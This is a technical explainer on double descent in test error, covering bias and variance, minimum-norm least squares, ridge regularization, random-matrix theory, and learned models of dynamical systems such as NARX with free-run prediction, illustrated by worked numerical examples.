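# Double descent: how test error changes as models grow, in general and in learned models of dynamical systems

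## The double-descent curve and the terms needed to read it

Double descent is a pattern in which a statistical or machine-learning model's error on new data falls, rises, and then falls again as the model grows. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) named the pattern. Textbooks already covered the first fall and the rise. The second fall drew attention because many neural networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict well.

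Much of the work on double descent concerns models that map one input to one output, such as an image to a label. In a dynamical system, the next value depends on past values. A model of such a system can predict one step ahead or a thousand, with or without new measurements along the way, and each choice gives a different error to plot.

### Test error, capacity and the classical U

A training set consists of n pairs, each with an input x and a target y. Training error is the model's average error over those pairs, and test error is its average error over new pairs. Theorists call the expected error over all possible new pairs the risk. For numerical targets, the error is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the target.

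Capacity is how flexible a model is. Belkin and colleagues equate it with the number of parameters, the coefficients that training adjusts, which is convenient but only sometimes accurate. A model with too little capacity underfits, meaning that it misses structure in the data. A model with too much overfits, meaning that it fits chance features of the training sample, so its training error is low but its test error is high. As capacity grows, test error should therefore fall and then rise, tracing a U with a "sweet spot" at the bottom. The textbook conclusion was that a model with zero training error will usually predict badly.

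Bias and variance explain the U. Imagine drawing the training set afresh many times and fitting the model each time. Bias is the gap between the average of those fitted predictions and the truth. Variance is how widely they scatter around their own average. If y equals a true value f(x) plus random noise of variance σ², and f̂(x) is the fitted prediction, then with E for the average over training sets and noise,

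E(y − f̂(x))² = σ² + (f(x) − E f̂(x))² + E(f̂(x) − E f̂(x))².

The three terms on the right are noise, squared bias and variance. If the true value is 10, the noise variance is 1, and the fits average 9 with a standard deviation of 2, the expected squared error is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

The classical U-shaped curve follows if extra capacity always lowers the bias and always raises the variance. The bias-variance decomposition is an identity and doesn't guarantee either trend. It still holds in double descent, but the variance stops rising past the peak. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves this for linear regression. The paper's definition of risk leaves out the noise variance σ², as is common in theory, so a theoretical curve can approach zero where a measured test error would level off at σ².

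### The interpolation threshold and the three horizontal axes

The interpolation threshold is the capacity at which a model can first fit its training data exactly. For example, a straight line has two coefficients and can pass through any two points with different x values, but generally not through three. In linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of p features, the threshold is normally at p = n, where n is the number of training examples. Models below the threshold are underparameterized, and models above it are overparameterized. For a network with several outputs, Belkin and colleagues expect the threshold to be at about as many parameters as the number of training examples times the number of outputs.

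Parameter count is too crude a measure of a neural network's complexity, because what a network can fit also depends on how and for how long it is trained. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples on which it reaches, on average, a training error close to zero. They expect that increasing this complexity may raise test error when it is near n, the number of training samples. They set the tolerance for "close to zero" at 0.1 by rule of thumb and cannot say in advance how wide the range around n will be, which leaves some room to fit the hypothesis to a curve after seeing it.

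The horizontal axis can show any of three quantities, including model size and the amount of data. In model-wise double descent, the data stay fixed and the model grows past the threshold. In sample-wise double descent, the model stays fixed and the data grow, so the curve starts in the overparameterized regime and ends in the classical one. In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran (2019) analyzes a linear model with 1,000 coefficients, whose test error peaks at 1,000 observations. By his approximate formula, the error above the noise increases about fivefold, from about 0.19 with 900 observations to about 1.0 with 990.

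Epoch-wise double descent occurs over training time, counted in epochs, or passes through the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues trained large networks whose test error fell, rose around the time the training error neared zero, and fell again. They interpreted this as crossing the same threshold, since longer training raises effective model complexity. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, instead attribute the pattern to informative features of the data that are slow to learn and so lower the test error late in training. In their experiments, the pattern appeared only above a critical amount of label noise, which is random error in the training targets, and a change to the training procedure removed it without reducing accuracy. An epoch-wise curve is therefore weak evidence about how a larger model would perform.

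### Least squares when many answers fit

Least squares takes a table X of features, with one row per observation and one column per feature, and a list y of targets. It chooses the coefficients b that minimize the sum of squared errors ‖y − Xb‖². There is normally one best b when there are fewer features than observations. With more features than observations, infinitely many choices of b give zero training error, so another rule is needed to choose among them.

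Take a single observation with features 1 and 2 and target 5. Two unknowns must satisfy one equation:

b₁ + 2b₂ = 5.

The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all solve b₁ + 2b₂ = 5. Their sums of squares are 25, 10 and 5, and no solution has a smaller sum than the last, so (1, 2) is the minimum-norm solution. The pseudoinverse, written X⁺, extends the inverse to matrices that have none. The formula b = X⁺y gives the least-squares solution when there is only one, and the minimum-norm least-squares solution when there are many. Here X⁺ is the column (1/5, 2/5), and multiplying it by y = 5 gives (1, 2).

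Adding a second observation, b₁ + b₂ = 4, gives two equations in two unknowns, which puts the problem exactly at the threshold. Only (3, 1) fits both equations, so there is no solution with a smaller sum of squares to choose, and the sum doubles to 10.

Ridge regression instead minimizes ‖y − Xb‖²/n + λ‖b‖², where λ sets how strongly large coefficients are penalized. For the single observation above, the ridge solution is (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ). At λ = 1 this is about (0.83, 1.67), which predicts 4.17 instead of the target 5. The coefficients are smaller, but the fit is no longer exact. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution returns to (1, 2), which is why Hastie and colleagues call the minimum-norm solution "ridgeless".

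Gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution without an explicit constraint on the norm, provided it starts from zero and takes small enough steps. It repeatedly changes the coefficients in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In the example, every step is along (1, 2), so the path from the origin ends at (1, 2). If it started at (5, 0), it would not move, because the error there is already zero.

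All of this also applies to some nonlinear models, such as random-feature models. Random features are fixed, randomly drawn nonlinear functions of the input, and training adjusts only the linear weights on them. An experimenter can increase the number of features far beyond n and still solve each fit with a pseudoinverse.

### The peak before it had a name

Belkin and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers may have overlooked double descent, partly because they nearly always used penalties that flatten the peak. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied with examples spanning thirty years in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*.

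The earliest work on double descent dates from 1989. In *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989) found that a classifier built with the pseudoinverse could do very well on its training examples and relatively poorly on new ones. They connected this with the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which measures how unequally the data vary in different directions. In another paper that year, they showed double descent on artificial data, with the amount of training data on the horizontal axis. Opper and co-workers, physicists studying a simple one-layer classifier called the perceptron, developed the first theory in 1990. They proved, in particular settings, that for very large models the pseudoinverse solution improves as soon as the ratio of observations to features moves away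 from 1 in either direction.

Researchers in pattern recognition came to call the effect "peaking". In 2000 Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data, and Loog and colleagues point out that his curves closely resemble those from 2019. Skurichina and Duin found that adding features of pure noise could improve a classifier at the peak. Some methods showed no peak. In the same line of work, the error of a linear support vector machine, which maximizes the gap between two classes, behaved monotonically. So the peak depends on the fitting rule as well as on the size of the model.

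Belkin and colleagues extended the double-descent claim to two-layer neural networks and random forests, as Loog and colleagues acknowledge. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that nothing about double descent is specific to neural networks, since a linear model on random features reproduces it.

### Learned models of dynamical systems

Engineers call the building of such models from measured inputs and outputs system identification. Ribeiro, Hendriks and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Occam's Razor in System Identification*, knew of no earlier study of double descent in that setting, and their set-up shows how the terms above transfer. Let u(t) be the input at time t, say the control signal sent to a motor, and y(t) the output, say the motor's speed. The model predicts y(t) from the recent past,

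x(t) = (u(t−1), u(t−2), y(t−1), y(t−2)),

as a weighted sum of m nonlinear features of x(t). Engineers know this as a nonlinear ARX, or NARX, model: autoregressive, because past outputs are among its inputs, with an external input u. A record of T time steps yields T rows and m columns, the threshold lies at m = T, and the pseudoinverse and the ridge penalty work as before.

The theorems of Hastie and colleagues assume that the rows are independent draws, but in data from a dynamical system, the target in one row reappears as an input in the next. Noise therefore enters the features as well as the targets. *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of noise. Measurement noise corrupts a reading without affecting the system, while process noise disturbs the system itself and so changes its later behavior.

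### One-step, free-run and direct prediction

In one-step prediction, the model always uses observed past outputs. In free-run simulation, which forecasters call recursive forecasting, it gets observed outputs only at the start and then uses its own predictions. Direct forecasting trains a separate model for each horizon h, which computes ŷ(t+h) from data up to time t without feeding predictions back. In a common variant, one model outputs the forecasts for all horizons as a vector. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) adds two hybrid strategies. In *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026) apply the bias-variance formula to each horizon separately and note that the irreducible part, the noise, typically grows with h.

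Suppose the true system loses a tenth of its value at each step, y(t+1) = 0.9y(t), and the learned model has a coefficient of 1.0 instead of 0.9. Starting from 10, the true values are 9 and 8.1. One-step prediction gives 10, then uses the measured value 9 as its next input and gives 9, so its errors are 1 and 0.9. Free run feeds its own prediction of 10 back in and gives 10 again, so its errors are 1 and 1.9. The error of 1.9 is the previous error passed through the true dynamics, 0.9 × 1, plus a new error from the wrong coefficient, 0.1 × 10. After many steps, the one-step error is close to zero, but the free-run prediction is still 10 while the true value is near zero.

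*LeapTS* (2026), a forecasting paper, turns this into a general bound. If one step of the true system increases the distance between two states by at most a factor of L, and the model's one-step error never exceeds ε, then the error after P steps is at most ε(Lᴾ − 1)/(L − 1). Over ten steps, this bound is about 16ε for L = 1.1 and 113ε for L = 1.5. When errors cancel, the total stays well below the bound.

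A good one-step score can therefore be weak evidence of a good model. Schoukens and Ljung observe that even a very simple linear model often predicts well one step ahead if the sampling is fast enough. *Online system identification in a Duffing oscillator by free energy minimisation* (2020) compares models of an oscillator with a nonlinear spring. A NARX model had a mean squared error of 0.0000583 one step ahead and 0.001 in simulation, about 17 times as much. Another nonlinear model had a one-step error within 0.02 percent of the NARX model's, but its simulation error was 7 percent lower.

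Free run also blurs what a parameter count measures. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, substitute the one-step model ŷ(t+1) = b₁y(t) + b₂y(t−1) into itself and get

ŷ(t+2) = (b₁² + b₂)y(t) + b₁b₂y(t−1).

Every linear two-step rule on these two past values has this form for some b₁ and b₂, so the best recursive and the best direct model are equally biased. Their variances differ because errors in b₁ and b₂ pass through a square and a product in the recursive model. With a third term, b₃y(t)y(t−1), the composed model has five terms governed by three coefficients. It and a direct model with three coefficients can each express functions that the other cannot. In a test on a standard benchmark series, with very small networks predicting two steps ahead, the recursive version had lower error and higher variance, contrary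 to the usual advice that recursion has high bias but low variance. This is a counterexample to that advice, but the short horizon and deliberately small networks mean that it doesn't support a general rule.

Direct forecasting does not feed predictions back into the model, but its vector form, which predicts several steps at once, can move the interpolation threshold. Under Belkin and colleagues' counting rule, a network that outputs the next 24 hourly values and trains on 1,000 examples would need around 24,000 parameters to fit them exactly, while a one-step network would need around 1,000.

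## Theory of the peak at the interpolation threshold

Suppose two observations have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and both true coefficients are 1, so the targets should be 2 and 2.1. If an error of 0.1 raises the second target to 2.2, the only exact fit is b = (0, 2), and each coefficient is off by 1. If the second observation were (1, −1) instead, the same error would give b = (1.05, 0.95). The error has a larger effect in the first case because (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) point in almost the same direction. The difference between the coefficients affects the targets only through the gap of 0.1 between the rows, so an exact fit divides the error by 0.1.

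The bad fit is harmless for some inputs. It correctly predicts 2 for a new input (1, 1), but for (1, −1) it predicts −2, while the true value is 0.

### Small singular values

The singular value decomposition extends this to any data matrix X, expressing it as a sum of terms s u vᵀ. Each v is a direction in feature space, each u is a pattern across the observations, and the singular value s measures how much the training data vary along v. In the example, the singular values are about 2.05 along a direction close to (1, 1) and 0.049 along a direction close to (1, −1).

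Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, write the targets as y = Xβ + e, where β is the best possible set of linear coefficients and e is whatever even those coefficients cannot capture. With at least as many observations as features, the error of the fitted model on a new input x, measured against the best linear prediction, is

x·b − x·β = Σ (1/s)(x·v)(u·e),

with one term for each singular value. A term is large when the training data barely vary along v, the new input does vary along it, and e has a component along u. With more features than observations there is an extra term for the part of β that lies outside the directions present in the data. That term grows gradually and does not cause the spike.

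The formula does not require e to be random. For example, e can come from curvature in the target function that a linear model cannot fit, so test error can peak even when the data have no noise.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the account on three public datasets of life expectancy, California house prices and diabetes. They fitted ordinary linear regression to a growing number of observations. In all three datasets, test error spiked when the number of observations equaled the number of features, and the smallest nonzero singular value was also lowest there. They then removed the proposed causes one at a time. The spike disappeared when they discarded the small singular values, when they kept the test inputs from varying along the weak directions, and when they replaced the targets with the output of a linear model, which makes e zero. These interventions are much better evidence for the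 mechanism than the fact that test error spiked where the singular value was lowest, although they cover only linear regression.

The smallest nonzero singular value dips at the threshold because each new row adds less in directions the earlier rows don't cover. With 100 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the first row has an average squared length of 100. The part of the second row perpendicular to the first has an average squared length of 99. By the hundredth row, the perpendicular part averages only 1, so the data barely cover the last direction. Later rows add to directions that are already covered, and the smallest singular value rises again. With far fewer than 100 rows, the missing directions have singular values of exactly zero. The pseudoinverse ignores these, so only small nonzero values increase the test error.

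For large matrices of this kind, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory describes the full distribution of singular values. The smallest nonzero one is close to |√n − √p|, where n is the number of observations and p is the number of features. For n = 100, this expression is about 2.9 at p = 50, zero at p = 100, and about 4.1 at p = 200.

### Risk on both sides of the threshold

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, turned this mechanism into exact formulas. Their features are independent standard normal variables, and the target is a linear function of all of them plus noise of variance σ². The model uses only p of the features and takes the least-squares or minimum-norm solution. Let B be the sum of squared true coefficients on the included features, and let q be the same sum for the omitted features plus σ². The expected squared error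 on a new observation, noise included, is

q (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p ≤ n − 2,

B (1 − n/p) + q (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2,

and infinite for the three values of p in between.

Since the features are independent, the omitted ones act exactly like extra noise, and q is the variance of everything the model cannot represent. The 1 in each bracket comes from the unrepresented part of a new observation, and the fraction comes from the unrepresented part of the training data after inversion.

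Above the threshold, the inversion multiplies q by the expected sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each entry is 1 divided by the squared length of the component of one row orthogonal to the other n − 1 rows. That squared length is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, and its reciprocal averages 1/(p − n − 1), so the n entries add up to n/(p − n − 1) on average. Below the threshold, the same argument applied to columns gives p/(n − p − 1). When the sum of squares has only one or two terms, values near zero are common enough to make the average reciprocal infinite. Any single fit still has a finite error, but rare, nearly singular datasets dominate the average.

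The term B(1 − n/p) is the signal lost above the threshold. The rows span only n of the p directions, and on average a fixed coefficient vector has a fraction n/p of its squared length in that span. The minimum-norm solution has no component outside the span.

In this worked example, n = 100 and σ² = 0.04. The squared coefficients sum to 1, and the jth is proportional to 1/j². Features enter the model in order, most useful first.

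| Features p | Unrepresented variance q | Multiplier of q | Signal lost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.070 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.087 |
| 26 | 0.063 | 1.36 | 0 | 0.085 |
| 98 | 0.046 | 99 | 0 | 4.57 |
| 129 | 0.045 | 4.57 | 0.224 | 0.43 |
| 150 | 0.044 | 3.04 | 0.332 | 0.47 |
| 1000 | 0.041 | 1.11 | 0.899 | 0.94 |

At p = 98 the model omits less than 1 percent of the signal, yet its risk is 4.57, more than 50 times the risk at p = 20. Noise contributes 3.96 of this, and the omitted signal contributes the other 0.61. Past the threshold the multiplier drops sharply and risk falls to 0.43 at p = 129, still five times the lowest risk below the threshold. Risk then climbs toward 1.04, the error of a model that always predicts zero. Despite the second descent, the best model in this example is a small one with 26 features.

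The risk curve depends heavily on the order in which features enter the model. When Belkin and colleagues added features at random, the first valley disappeared, and when the signal was strong enough, including every feature gave the lowest risk.

### Random matrices beyond the Gaussian case

In the limit of large n and p with a fixed ratio γ = p/n, and with no omitted features, the two fractions become γ/(1 − γ) and 1/(γ − 1). Both diverge at γ = 1. Hastie and colleagues proved that this behavior extends from independent Gaussian features to correlated features, non-Gaussian features, and the outputs of a one-layer network with random weights and a purely nonlinear activation. For the network outputs, the limiting risk matches the one for Gaussian features. They also bound the error of their approximation when n and p are finite.

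Below the threshold, the risk of least squares does not depend on the correlations between features, even though correlated features also produce small singular values. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo, 2026) gives the expected variance as σ² times the average of tr(Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹), where X is the matrix of training inputs and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If the features barely vary in some direction, the training data determine that coefficient poorly, but new inputs barely vary in that direction either. The two effects cancel exactly, but only if new inputs have the same covariance as the training inputs. This leaves only the near-singularity that arises by chance when X has about as many rows as columns.

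In a plain linear model, the number of parameters is tied to the input dimension. To vary them separately, Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, fitted N random features of d-dimensional inputs to n observations. They computed the limiting test error as N, n and d grow in proportion, and found that it peaks at N = n. In one example, with a linear target, three observations per input dimension, and features that set negative values to zero, test error diverges at the threshold as the ridge penalty shrinks, even without noise. Simulations agree closely with the theory. Mei and Montanari took N, n and d to infinity before taking the penalty to zero, and they only conjecture that the minimum-norm solution has the same limit.

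In this model both the bias and the variance peak, whereas in linear regression only the variance does. This is partly because Mei and Montanari define bias by averaging over label noise alone, so it includes the effects of an unlucky draw of inputs or random features.

Adlam and Pennington, in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020), define bias and variance by averaging over all three sources of randomness: label noise, the sampling of training inputs, and initialization, meaning the draw of the random features. The bias then falls steadily as the model widens. The variance diverges at the threshold even without label noise, because sampling and initialization interact. Averaging the predictions over many draws of either one removes this divergence. D'Ascoli and co-workers, in *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020), divide the variance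 differently and attribute the peak to label noise and initialization. The two papers agree on the total error and differ only in how they label its parts. The peak can therefore be called a "variance explosion" in linear regression, but for random features, whether that term is accurate depends on the definition of variance.

### Aliasing and multiple peaks

Another way to describe the peak uses no bias or variance. A wave that completes 0.9 of a cycle between measurements can give the same readings as one that completes 0.1 of a cycle. Engineers call this aliasing: a signal that the measurements cannot resolve looks like a different one. Transtrum and co-workers (2025) generalized the idea to regression. Write the targets as Mθ + Uφ, where M holds the modeled features and U the unmodeled ones. The fitted coefficients are then

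M⁺Mθ + M⁺Uφ.

The second term is the unmodeled signal that the fit wrongly attributes to the modeled features. It can become very large when M has a small nonzero singular value, since M⁺ contains the reciprocals of these values. The matrix M⁺U depends only on the inputs and the choice of features, so a modeler can compute it before seeing the targets. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026) studies the same amplification in simplified models of physical systems and reports that the aliasing theory accurately predicts the locations of all the peaks but not the exact shape of the curve.

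Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, solved a case in which the features really are waves. A function on D equally spaced points is a sum of D waves with random coefficients. The fit uses n of the points and p of the waves, both chosen at random. Write a = n/D and c = p/D, and let σ² be the total noise relative to a total signal of 1. As D grows, the squared error in the coefficients approaches

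1 − 2c + (1 + σ²) c(1 − c)/(a − c) below the threshold,

1 − 2a + (1 + σ²) a(1 − a)/(c − a) above it.

Belkin and colleagues had already derived the second line without noise, but the first line and the noise are new. If the fit uses a quarter of the points and there is no noise, the error is 1 with no waves, 3.8 with a fifth of them, 4.25 with three tenths, and 0.75 with all of them. There is a peak and a second fall but no first fall. With σ² above 1, the full model does worse than predicting zero everywhere. Xu and colleagues confirmed the formulas in simulations with 512 and 1,024 points. When they also simulated coefficients that shrink as 1/j² and added the largest first, both falls appeared. Choosing rows and columns at random is enough to produce the peak, even though the Fourier matrix itself is completely regular.

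A test error curve can also have more than one peak. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 30 features, 15 with a variance of 10 and 15 with a variance of 1. The test error of unpenalized regression peaks near 15 observations and again at 30. At 15 observations, the high-variance features are just enough to fit the data by themselves, and the low-variance features, which carry nearly all of the signal in this example, act as noise. At 30, the full set of features reaches its own interpolation threshold.

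Random-feature models can have two peaks for a related reason, one where the number of observations equals the input dimension and one where it equals the number of features. In *Multiple Descent* (2021), Chen et al. constructed linear regressions with any number of peaks at chosen locations. Their constructions add features with specially designed distributions, so they don't show that multiple peaks are common. They do show that a second peak in an empirical curve is not evidence against the singular-value explanation, and that a single parameter count may not locate every peak.

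### Gradient descent and the smallest eigenvalue

The results so far concern exact solutions. Gradient descent stops after some number of steps k, and it learns slowest along the directions with the smallest singular values. Let μ = s²/n, which is the eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix for a given direction. If training starts from zero with step size α, the error of the coefficient along v is

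−(1 − αμ)ᵏ (β·v) + [1 − (1 − αμ)ᵏ] (u·e)/s.

The first part is the signal the model has not yet learned. The second is the familiar magnified error, which grows toward its full size as training proceeds. After 100 steps with α = 0.05, the unlearned part has shrunk by 99.4 percent in a direction with μ = 1, but by only 0.5 percent in a direction with μ = 0.001.

Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, studied the unlearned part. For noiseless linear data, they proved an upper bound on the error whose main term is

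E[(1 − αμ₀)²ᵏ] (‖β‖² + ν²(2 + p)),

where μ₀ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue and ν² is the variance of the random starting coefficients. Since μ₀ dips at the threshold, this term peaks there, even though the exact solution in the same noiseless setting has no peak. A bound can peak when the true error does not, but in their simulation with 20 observations and up to 100 features, the measured error peaked as well.

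This peak differs from the one in the risk formulas. The simulation uses ν² = 1/p, so the term can never exceed ‖β‖² + 1 + 2/p, and further training shrinks it. The error from noise instead grows with training. In the direction with μ = 0.001, stopping after 100 steps produces only 0.5 percent of the error that exact inversion would. Short training therefore suppresses the noise peak but leaves some of the signal unlearned.

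*Deep Double Descent* tied the threshold for neural networks to the training procedure, and the formula above gives a reason in the linear case. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (Liu and Flanigan, 2023) lists initialization, learning rate, feature scaling, normalization, batch size and optimizer among the factors that decide whether a peak appears. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that practitioners should no longer expect double descent if they use early stopping with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of data.

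### How a ridge penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression limits the effect of small singular values by replacing each factor 1/s with s/(s² + nλ), which never exceeds 1/(2√(nλ)). In the example that opened this section, setting nλ = 0.1 reduces the factor for the weak direction from 20.5 to 0.48, and the factor for the strong direction only from 0.49 to 0.48.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, with the best choice of λ, the peak disappears completely in some linear models. For independent Gaussian features with equal variances and a target that is linear in them, the best nλ is pσ²/‖β‖², whatever the number of observations. With 500 features, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.5, that is 125. The expected risk is then

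σ² + E Σ σ²/(s² + pσ²/‖β‖²),

summed over all p directions, with s = 0 for those absent from the data. Adding an observation cannot lower any singular value, so no term in the sum can grow, and more data never hurt. The theorem holds for every sample size and every true β, not only in a limit. A penalty above the best value also gives a curve that never rises.

They proved a matching result for model size. The model projects the input onto a random subspace and then fits a ridge regression to the projected features. With the best ridge penalty for each subspace size, a larger subspace never raises the expected risk.

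That conclusion depends on the subspace being random. In the worked example, features instead enter in order of usefulness. If we apply the same risk formula, count omitted signal as noise and take the singular values from the Marchenko–Pastur law, the risk with the best ridge penalty is about 0.087 at p = 20, 0.23 at p = 98, 0.44 at p = 150 and 0.94 at p = 1000. The penalty stabilizes the fit at the threshold, which cuts the risk at p = 98 by a factor of about 20 and removes the peak. The larger models are still worse because ridge does not make up for spreading the coefficients over hundreds of nearly useless features.

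There are exceptions even for sample size. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a distribution with two features, one noise-free and the other rare and extremely noisy. The same penalty applies to both, and the best achievable risk rises from just under 8.16 with one observation to just over 8.17 with two. The increase is tiny, and the example is artificial. For Gaussian features with unequal variances, they conjecture that tuned ridge never gets worse with more data, and their numerical checks are consistent with this.

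The true σ² and β are unknown in practice, but Hastie and colleagues proved that choosing λ by cross-validation, which measures error on held-out observations, does as well as the best penalty in the large-sample limit. A flat error curve from a study that tunes its penalty is therefore weak evidence that the underlying near-singularity is absent. A tall peak in an unpenalized fit may also vanish once the penalty is tuned.

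### Dependent rows, fixed features and shifted inputs

The simplest of these models are far from most real data. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) proves double descent for Gaussian features before turning to more general ones. It compares Gaussian features to white noise and acknowledges that they often have little practical use. Real features differ in strength and in how they relate to the target. Klishin and colleagues also object that averaging over random matrices hides the effect of any particular choice of features or measurement points. Finally, the features in all of these theorems stay fixed during training, whereas a neural network changes its features as it trains.

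For dynamical systems, the assumption of independent rows causes the most trouble. The argument about the hundredth row relied on each row being a fresh draw, but consecutive rows in a NARX model share most of their entries, shifted by one place. The derivation of the risk formulas also requires the error e to be independent of X, which it isn't, because past noise enters the features. Carriero and colleagues note that the original theory of benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible, also assumed independent data, and that later work has extended it to dependent processes. A nearly singular X still magnifies errors, since the algebra of singular values holds for any matrix, but the peak's height may differ from the one derived by averaging over independent rows.

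In one-step prediction below the threshold, weakly varying directions add little error because new inputs hardly vary along them. In free-run simulation, the model takes its own predictions as inputs and can drift along those directions, where its coefficients are least reliable. Its free-run error can then be large even at a model size where its one-step error is small.

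## Theory of the second fall in error

Past the interpolation threshold, training error is zero at every model size, so it cannot explain why a larger model predicts better. Many solutions fit the training data exactly, and test error depends on which one the training method finds. In least squares, gradient descent started from zero finds the minimum-norm solution.

### Why gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution

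Hastie and colleagues give a short proof. One step of gradient descent changes the coefficients from b to

b + tXᵀ(y − Xb),

where t is the step size. Multiplying Xᵀ by any list of numbers gives a weighted sum of the rows of X, so if training starts at zero, the coefficients are always a weighted sum of the training rows. If t is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the steps converge to a least-squares solution. With more features than observations, this solution normally fits the data exactly.

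Only one exact fit is a weighted sum of the rows of X. If b and b′ both fit exactly, then X(b′ − b) = 0, so their difference is perpendicular to every row. If both were weighted sums of the rows, their difference would be one too, and the only weighted sum of the rows that is perpendicular to every row is zero. This fit also has the smallest norm. If we call it b, any other exact fit equals b + d for some nonzero d perpendicular to the rows, and by Pythagoras its squared norm is ‖b‖² + ‖d‖².

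The starting point matters because gradient descent never changes the part of the coefficients that is perpendicular to the rows. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem*, calculated the effect for independent standard normal features. Let γ = p/n, let r be the variance of the true signal, and let v be the variance of the untrained model's predictions. Above the threshold, the test error after long training, noise included, is

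(1 − 1/γ)(r + v) + σ²γ/(γ − 1).

With r = 1 and σ² = 0.25, a model with twice as many features as observations has an error of 1.0 if it starts from zero and 1.5 if it starts from random weights with v = 1. With ten times as many features, the errors are 1.18 and 2.08. The larger model retains more of its random start because the observations span a smaller share of the directions in its weight space. Simulations with 1,000 observations matched the formula. In Li and Goldenfeld's formula, the retained start only adds error, and the fall after the peak comes entirely from the noise term, although they present the lasting effect of the starting point as part of the reason that large networks generalize.

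### How extra features lower the norm

Adding features cannot raise the smallest norm among exact fits, because the old solution still fits exactly when the new features have coefficients of zero. Adding features usually lowers that norm. In the earlier example of one observation with features 1 and 2 and target 5, the minimum-norm solution was (1, 2), and its squared coefficients summed to 5. A third feature with the value 2 changes the solution to (5/9, 10/9, 10/9), and the sum falls to about 2.8.

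Belkin and colleagues originally attributed the second descent to the smaller norm of the solutions that larger models find. They argued that, for random features, a smaller norm means a smoother function, and that smoothness suits many real problems. To illustrate this, they fitted ten points exactly with 40 random features, then with 4,000. The norm, scaled for the number of features, fell from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve looked smoother.

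A smaller norm does not guarantee a smaller error. For independent features of equal variance, Hastie and colleagues found that the squared norm above the threshold approaches ‖β‖²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). With ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the squared norm falls from 3.41 to 0.75 to 0.13 as γ goes from 1.1 to 2 to 10. The risk, excluding the noise in the new observation, falls from 2.59 to 0.75 and then rises to 0.93. Shrinking the coefficients reduces the effect of noise, but eventually it removes too much of the signal. If the noise variance σ² is at least ‖β‖², the error keeps falling after the peak but stays above that of a model that always predicts zero.

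Small norms help more when the features all depend on the same few hidden variables. Hastie and colleagues also analyzed a model in which each feature is a noisy measurement of such variables and the target depends on them too. Each new feature then adds information about the hidden variables. For natural choices of the parameters, the risk falls throughout the overparameterized range and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. In that limit, the best ridge penalty also shrinks to zero, so fitting the data exactly is as good as fitting with any ridge penalty.

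Rules other than minimum norm can also produce a second fall. Ribeiro and colleagues averaged 1,000 fits, each using a random subset of the features just large enough to match the data. The average also fits the data essentially exactly, and its test error fell as the number of features grew past the threshold.

### Benign overfitting

Benign overfitting is a stronger condition than a second descent, which requires only that error fall after the peak. In benign overfitting, the model fits noisy data exactly, yet its error approaches the lowest possible level as the amount of data grows. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions under which the minimum-norm solution achieves this.

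Their answer depends on the eigenvalues ω₁ ≥ ω₂ ≥ … of the covariance matrix of the features, which are the variances of the features along their principal directions. After setting aside the k largest, they measure the remaining tail with two effective ranks:

rₖ = (ωₖ₊₁ + ωₖ₊₂ + …) / ωₖ₊₁,

Rₖ = (ωₖ₊₁ + ωₖ₊₂ + …)² / (ωₖ₊₁² + ωₖ₊₂² + …).

Both ranks measure how many directions in the tail have similar variance. They equal the number of tail eigenvalues when those eigenvalues are all equal, and are close to 1 when one dominates.

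| Eigenvalues | r₀ | R₀ | r₁ | R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, 0.03125 | 1.97 | 2.91 | 1.94 | 2.82 |

Extending the flat tail raises r₁ and R₁ without limit. If the eigenvalues in the second row keep halving, rₖ never exceeds 2 and Rₖ never exceeds 3, however many features the model has.

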